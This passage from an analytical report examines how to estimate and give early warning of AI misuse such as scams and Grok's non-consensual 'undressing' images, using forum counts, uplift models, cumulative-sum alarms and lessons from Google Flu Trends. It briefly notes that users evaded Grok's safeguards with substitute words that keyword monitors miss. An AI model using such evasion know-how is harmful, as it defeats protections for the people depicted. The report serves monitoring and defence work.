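Anterola and colleagues raise another problem with relying on counts of people. If AI agents carry out attacks by themselves, the number of attacks may depend on what the agents can do rather than on how many criminals there are. Suppose 100 criminals each attack ten firms a year, and agents then let each of them attack 1,000. Attempts would rise from 1,000 to 100,000 a year without any new criminals.

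Events in 2026 support parts of both arguments. Forum members moved quickly to AI coding tools in January, which doesn't fit a theory of slow adoption, but they had trouble making money from the results, as the bottleneck argument predicts. Outside cybercrime, the 14-fold jump in the number of Grok images at the turn of the year shows that adoption can be very fast when people don't need skill or a way to move money.

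None of this shows how many of the year's cyberattacks succeeded because of AI. Hughes and colleagues studied forum posts up to July, and Anterola and colleagues modelled harm rather than counting attacks. A direct check would need incident reports that record what the AI did and whether the attackers could have managed without it. Anterola and colleagues hope that reporting duties under the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, will help. For now, adoption evidence is the better basis for estimating how many criminals use AI. It shouldn't set the upper limit for next year, when the tools and the number of attacks per criminal may be very different.

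### Turning an indicator into a number of actors

An indicator should enter a threat model as a range, with every step between the count and the number of actors written down. The formula for the number of people needs one more factor:

actors = counted accounts × precision ÷ (recall × accounts per person) × share who attempt the harm

In this hypothetical example, an analyst finds 3,000 forum accounts asking for an AI tool that writes scam messages:

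| Input | Value for the low estimate | Value for the high estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Precision | 50% | 90% |
| Recall | 40% | 5% |
| Accounts per person | 2 | 1 |
| Share who go on to attempt a scam | 10% | 50% |
| **Actors** | **About 190** | **27,000** |

The two results differ by a factor of 144, but they assume that every input is at its extreme in the same direction. If the errors are independent and each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the analyst can combine them approximately. For each input, let W be the high value divided by the low one. Then:

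ln(combined W) = √[sum of (ln W)²]

The four values of W are 1.8, 8, 2 and 5, which give a combined factor of about 16. The range around the central estimate of 2,250 actors is therefore roughly 560 to 9,000. Knowing the recall exactly would reduce the factor to about 6, while knowing the precision exactly would reduce it only to 15. The analyst should therefore spend the next month looking for missed accounts instead of rereading the ones already found.

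The errors in these inputs may not be independent, as this approach assumes. For example, someone who underestimates how much happens in private chats may get both the recall and the share of active scammers wrong. Murray and colleagues use simulation to handle uncertainty and draw all the inputs for each run from the same expert, which preserves some of the links between errors.

Some indicators count things other than people, such as software projects. 10a Labs classed 411 software projects built on uncensored models as explicitly malicious. If each had one author and no other users, there would be at most 411 actors. If 100 people used each project for an attack, there could be about 41,000. An analyst who enters 411 as the number of actors has assumed the first case, perhaps without noticing.

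### What AI adds to older tools

The added effect of AI is the expected harm with it minus the expected harm without it. Returning to the hypothetical scammers:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scammers | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Attempts each | 200 | 300 |
| Chance of success | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Loss per success | $400 | $400 |
| **Expected harm** | **$400,000** | **$864,000** |

AI adds $464,000. Part of this comes from growth in the number of actors multiplied by the number of attempts, which rose by a factor of 1.8. Murray and colleagues call this growth "volume uplift". The higher success rate accounts for the rest.

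If a forum study found that 700 of the 1,200 scammers use AI, at least 500 of those 700 would have been scammers already. Treating all 700 as newcomers would raise the estimated added harm to $824,000, which is 78% too high. This mistake is easy to make with adoption data because Hughes and colleagues found that AI mostly replaced methods such as copying code from elsewhere, largely among people who already had the skills.

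Capability tests also need a comparison with what attackers can do without the model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends asking how a model's performance changes a credible route to harm. A model that solves a hard task adds little risk if attackers could already buy the solution.

The choice of baseline can hide a large increase in risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against comparing a new model only with existing ones. If five successive models each raise the risk by 10% over the previous level, each increase looks small, but the total increase is 61%. A fixed baseline avoids this problem. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons, for example, uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline.

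Even a fixed baseline can be hard to measure. Experts told the Federation of American Scientists (2026) that uncertain data and the role of hands-on laboratory skill make it difficult to quantify what AI adds in biology. In Righetti's model, AI raises the yearly chance of an epidemic roughly sevenfold, but the 90% range for that chance without AI help spans a factor of 70.

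## Using the indicators for early warning

Indicators can give early warning by detecting changes in misuse, even if they can't be used to estimate how many people are involved, which a threat model requires. An indicator that consistently misses half of all misuse can still show when misuse doubles. But the data must arrive early enough for someone to use them.

A useful warning has a baseline (the normal count), a threshold (how far above normal the count must go), lead time before the harm, and someone who has agreed to act on it. For AI misuse, the last two are usually the hard parts.

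### A simple alarm

Health departments often use a cumulative sum, which adds up each week's excess over the baseline:

sum this week = max[0, sum last week + count − baseline − allowance]

The allowance is a margin for ordinary variation. The sum can't go below zero, so a run of quiet weeks can't cancel out a later rise. In this invented series of requests for fake nudes on a forum, the baseline is 100 a week, the allowance is 10 and the threshold is 50:

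| Week | Requests | Excess over 110 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 | −6 | 0 |
| 2 | 97 | −13 | 0 |
| 3 | 112 | +2 | 2 |
| 4 | 95 | −15 | 0 |
| 5 | 118 | +8 | 8 |
| 6 | 121 | +11 | 19 |
| 7 | 125 | +15 | 34 |
| 8 | 131 | +21 | **55 (alarm)** |

The sum passes the threshold in the fourth week of the rise, although no single week stands out. A rule requiring 140 requests in one week would never have triggered. A threshold of 30 would have triggered the alarm a week earlier but would also cause more false alarms.

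One week of heavy news coverage can set off this alarm by itself, since 170 requests would add 60 to the sum. Running the same calculation on a control term helps identify such alarms.

Analysts usually choose the threshold by deciding how many false alarms they can tolerate. *Mobile Phone–based Infectious Disease Surveillance System, Sri Lanka*, which tested the method on reports from vets, allowed one every 52 weeks. An analyst who applied that limit to each of 50 search terms, sites and forums would get about one false alarm a week.

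Choosing a baseline period is just as difficult. *An automated, broad-based, near real-time public health surveillance system* describes a hospital monitoring system in Australia that missed outbreaks of diarrhoea and whooping cough in its early days, which the paper attributes to a short baseline. For AI misuse, a long baseline is also a problem, because much of the data may predate the current tools.

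### What Google Flu Trends got wrong

The best-documented attempt to use search data for early warning is Google Flu Trends, which started in November 2008. It estimated the share of American doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) also measures using data from clinics. According to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*, Google's estimates came out one to two weeks before the CDC's figure.

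*Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) describes how Google compared the 50 million most common search queries with official flu figures from 2003 to 2007 and built a model from the 45 that matched best. With so many queries and only a few winters of data, some will match by luck, or because people type them every winter for other reasons. The model explained 91% of the variation in the national figures used to build it, but only 64% in later ones. For New York, the share dropped from 89% to 3%.

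In spring 2009 a new flu virus, H1N1, spread through the United States, and Google's flu model detected about 3% of the extra doctor visits. Google rebuilt the model that autumn. In the winter of 2012–13 the new version overestimated the extra visits by a factor of 2.7 and put the peak three weeks late.

That winter the estimates also passed the epidemic threshold eight weeks before the official figures did. They had been eight weeks early the winter before as well, so they were probably just too high. Someone who only checked whether the alarm came before the epidemic would have counted the eight-week lead as a success.

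*The Parable of Google Flu* calls the large errors "largely avoidable". Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, showed how to avoid many of them. They point out that Google did not keep updating its model as new CDC figures arrived, ignored the seasonal pattern of flu, and merged all the search terms into one number, so it couldn't drop a term that no longer tracked flu. Their model, ARGO, combines separate search terms with past CDC figures and recalculates their weights every week using the previous two years of data.

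They compared typical errors with those from simply repeating last week's official figure, which they set at 1:

| Method | March 2009 to July 2015 | Winter 2012–13 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat last week's official figure | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Google Flu Trends | 2.22 | 4.45 |
| Model using only recent official figures | 0.96 | 1.19 |
| ARGO (searches and official figures) | 0.61 | 0.69 |

Google Flu Trends, which Google has since discontinued, was less accurate than assuming that flu levels had not changed since the previous week. Adding search data to the official figures still cut the error by more than a third. Searches respond quickly to a sudden outbreak, while the official figures limit the error when worried people search more. *Improved Real-Time Influenza Surveillance*, which applied this combined method, called ARGO, to eight Latin American countries, mentions the same protection against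 search spikes caused by news.

Analysts can't yet correct indicators of AI misuse the way they could correct Google Flu Trends, because there is no equivalent of the CDC's flu figures. Hotline reports depend on where analysts look, and outsiders can't see the platforms' logs. Without a regular count of actual misuse, an analyst can't tell when a search term has stopped tracking it. A large survey repeated every six months with the same questions would be slow, but analysts could use it to detect drift as large as that in Google Flu Trends.

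### Would public data have given notice of AI misuse?

Three episodes from earlier sections can serve as tests, but they are easy ones because researchers now know which counts rose and which words to search for, which nobody knew at the time. A fair test would also include all the jumps in counts that turned out to be false alarms.

Uploads of celebrity deepfake models to Civitai jumped in August 2024, when the image generator Flux came out. Anyone could count them through the site's public API, so a monthly count would have shown the jump at the start of September. Hawkins and colleagues published their count in May 2025, the month Civitai banned models of real people. A monthly count would therefore have given Civitai, or anyone pressing it to act, about eight months' notice. It would not have helped the first victims, because people can use a model as soon as it is online. The earliest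 sign was the release of Flux, which was public news and a better image generator than earlier ones.

GitHub records when each project began, so a monthly count of applications built on uncensored models could have shown their acceleration in mid-2025, before 10a Labs finished collecting its data in March 2026. An alarm based on model uploads would have come later, in November 2025, when producers published 132 models made with a new automated tool, after none in October. However, nobody has matched the applications with a count of attacks or victims, so it is unknown whether either alarm would have come before any harm. A simple count could also have missed further growth, because a GitHub search returns at most 1,000 results and the count for a popular term would have stopped rising at that limit.

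**Grok.** The public signs appeared in this order:

| Date | Sign | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | The Midas Project, an AI watchdog, warns xAI | Four months before |
| Late December | X adds a button for editing images | Just before |
| 28–31 December | Users' requests to undress women become a trend | During |
| 2 January 2026 | French prosecutors and India's IT ministry respond | During |
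| 5 January | AI Forensics publishes its first sample | During |
| 23 January | The OECD's incident database has an entry | After X's restrictions |

The first two dates come from Deepfake Watch, the next two from Futurism and the fifth from AI Forensics. Only the first two signs preceded the surge, and neither measured demand. The Midas Project had warned about what the product could do, calling it "essentially a nudification tool waiting to be exploited".

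A count of requests could not have given warning of the first images, because Grok answered in the same thread, but it could have helped prevent most of the later ones. Grok posted about 4.4 million images of all kinds in the nine days from 31 December. If it had posted them at an even rate, switching off the feature at the end of 2 January would have prevented two-thirds of the total.

By then the problem was obvious without a statistical alarm. Deepfake Watch cites a Reuters analysis that recorded 102 attempts in ten minutes to undress women. Yet X didn't restrict the feature until 8 or 9 January. Bloomberg's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reported on 19 January that the US government had hardly intervened. A rule agreed in advance would have been more useful than better data. For example, X could commit to switching off image editing for a day whenever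 requests to undress people double overnight.

An indicator can give earlier warning when people take longer to get from interest to action. *Can Online GenAI Discussion Serve as Bellwether for Labor Market Shifts?* (Cao, Hua et al., 2025) found that online discussion of language models came one to seven months before changes in job postings, hiring and job tenure. The study compared several measures across 13 occupations over only two years, so some of these leads may be due to chance. A lead of months is plausible for hiring, which is slow, but someone who wants a fake nude can get one in a minute. Public data may be more useful for early warning of misuse that takes preparation, such as a fraud scheme that needs a website and a way to collect money, though nobody seems to have tested this.

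### Why most alarms about rare events are false

When real cases are very rare, even a small error rate among everyone else produces far more false alarms than real ones. The precision of an alarm is:

precision = (p × c) ÷ [p × c + (1 − p) × f]

Here p is the share of people who are real cases, c is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of everyone else that it flags by mistake. Suppose ten of a chatbot's million users are planning a serious attack:

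| Real cases caught | Others flagged by mistake | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 9 | 50,000 | 0.02% |
| 99% | 1% | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 10 | 100 | 9% |

The detector in the second row correctly classifies 99% of people in both groups but still raises about 1,000 false alarms for every real one. If a second check on the people it flagged caught 90% of the real cases and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, about nine true alarms and 100 false ones would be left. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which they may not, since both could easily flag a novelist researching a poisoning.

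The same detector works well where misuse is common. If 10% of a website's million visitors want abusive images, about 92% of the visitors the detector flags will be people who want them.

Alarms about whole populations have the same problem, because outbreaks are rare too. In *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection*, Mathes, Lall and colleagues (2017) added 300 artificial outbreaks to two years of emergency-room records from New York. They set each method to raise no alarm on 95% of ordinary days, which still leaves about 18 false alarms a year for each illness. The best method caught 19% of the outbreaks, the cumulative-sum method caught under 2%, and fewer than 7% of any method's alarms were correct.

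The test was hard because many of the outbreaks were tiny. The diarrhoea outbreaks added an average of six cases a day to the usual 144. A 14-fold jump like Grok's would be much easier to detect, but a slow rise in the number of people seeking help with malware might look a lot like those small outbreaks.

### Alerts about populations and alerts about people

A precision of 7% can be good enough if the response is cheap. Suppose switching off an image tool for a day costs the operator $50,000 and prevents $2 million of harm when the alarm is real. Switching it off is worthwhile if the alarm has more than a 2.5% chance of being real. A 7% chance is far too low to justify a police search of someone's home.

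Public indicators are suited only to guiding general precautions, not action against individuals. A rise in searches or downloads can justify examining a product more closely, adding moderators or warning schools, but it doesn't identify anyone. Forum posts sometimes include a username, but a request may be a joke or come from someone who will never act on it.

Alerts about individuals come mostly from platforms, which can link a request to an account. Novak (2026), in *Elon Musk Trained Grok Users to Expect Sexual Deepfakes*, reports that xAI passes child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports. xAI said in a court filing that this had helped lead to the arrest of at least 244 users. These cases start from material that someone appears to have made or requested, which is far stronger evidence than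 a prediction about what they might do. The number of arrests doesn't show how accurate the reports were without the number of people xAI reported and what investigators found in each case. The filing was part of a lawsuit in which xAI blamed a user for what Grok had produced, so the company had a reason to present its record well.

### Who does the monitoring

Platforms have the fastest and most complete data, but they lose money or users when they restrict a popular feature. Child-protection bodies such as NCMEC and the Internet Watch Foundation can pass cases to the police, though they mostly deal with abuse that has already happened.

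The UK AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund supported a six-month project in which ISD tracked nudify sites and requests for deepfakes. The project produced a snapshot, but early warning requires ongoing monitoring. The AI Security Institute could fund a permanent version with a fixed list of sites and a direct contact at each major platform.

Incident databases record harm and are not designed to predict it. Their entries can also be wrong. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-generated entry, describes about 3 million images as non-consensual, but the estimate behind that figure did not consider consent. An analyst who used such entries as the official data in a model like ARGO would build their errors into the model.

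Regulators can force a company to act, but they usually do so after the misuse has occurred. Indicator reports that Australia's eSafety Commissioner threatened to use her powers over Grok and that the European Commission asked X to keep its documents. Fontana and colleagues call for independent auditing of chatbots built into social networks. Auditors with access to live request counts could give the earliest warning if they were allowed to publish it or report it to a regulator.

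None of these bodies seems to publish a running count of AI misuse together with a threshold and the name of whoever must respond.

### Privacy, law and access

Monitoring can harm the people it is meant to protect. A forum request may contain a woman's name, photo and workplace, and a researcher who saves it makes another copy. ISD stored none of the abusive material it came across, partly for this reason and partly to limit its legal risk and its staff's exposure to the material. As a result, nobody can reclassify the old images if the definition of abuse changes, which makes it harder to keep a consistent baseline.

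The law also limits what researchers can test. Possessing child sexual abuse images is a crime in many countries, even for research. A researcher in the UK who tests a nudify tool on a stranger's photo could commit the offence they are studying. Legal protection for approved researchers, with strict storage rules, would help, but it would have to exclude people who merely call themselves researchers.

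Researchers can lose access to the data at any time. Fontana and colleagues spread their requests across ten accounts created for the study, because X was more likely to block a single account that made them all. They also relied on the same connection that X's own web page uses, which X can change. Grok's app is even harder to monitor. IBTimes UK reports that the app keeps users' creations private by default and hides when they were made. Without dates, there is no time series on which to set an alert.

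When a source closes, the count drops, and an alarm set to detect only rises will not go off. A smaller change in access can instead raise the count and set off a false alarm. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks* warns that new ways of collecting data can make a disease seem to be spreading when it isn't. Analysts should record every change in access and start a new baseline after a big one.

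People also change their behaviour once they know what the monitors count. Fontana and colleagues cite an audit of 43 incidents in which Grok users got around safeguards with substitute words, which a keyword count would also miss. If a monitor publishes its keywords, users can avoid them, and a seller can post them thousands of times to make a tool look popular. But secrecy makes errors harder to find. Google never released the raw data behind Flu Trends, so outsiders could not fully reproduce its results. A reasonable compromise is to share search terms only with vetted researchers, as Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro did with site names.

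A public alert can advertise the tool it warns about, as news coverage of nudify apps in 2019 and 2021 seems to have done. It can also distort the indicator, because readers who look up the tool raise the next week's search count, which then appears to confirm the alarm. Monitors can reduce both problems by telling the app store or hosting company first and leaving the tool's name out of anything they publish. They should also record the date of each alert so they can exclude the following weeks from the baseline.
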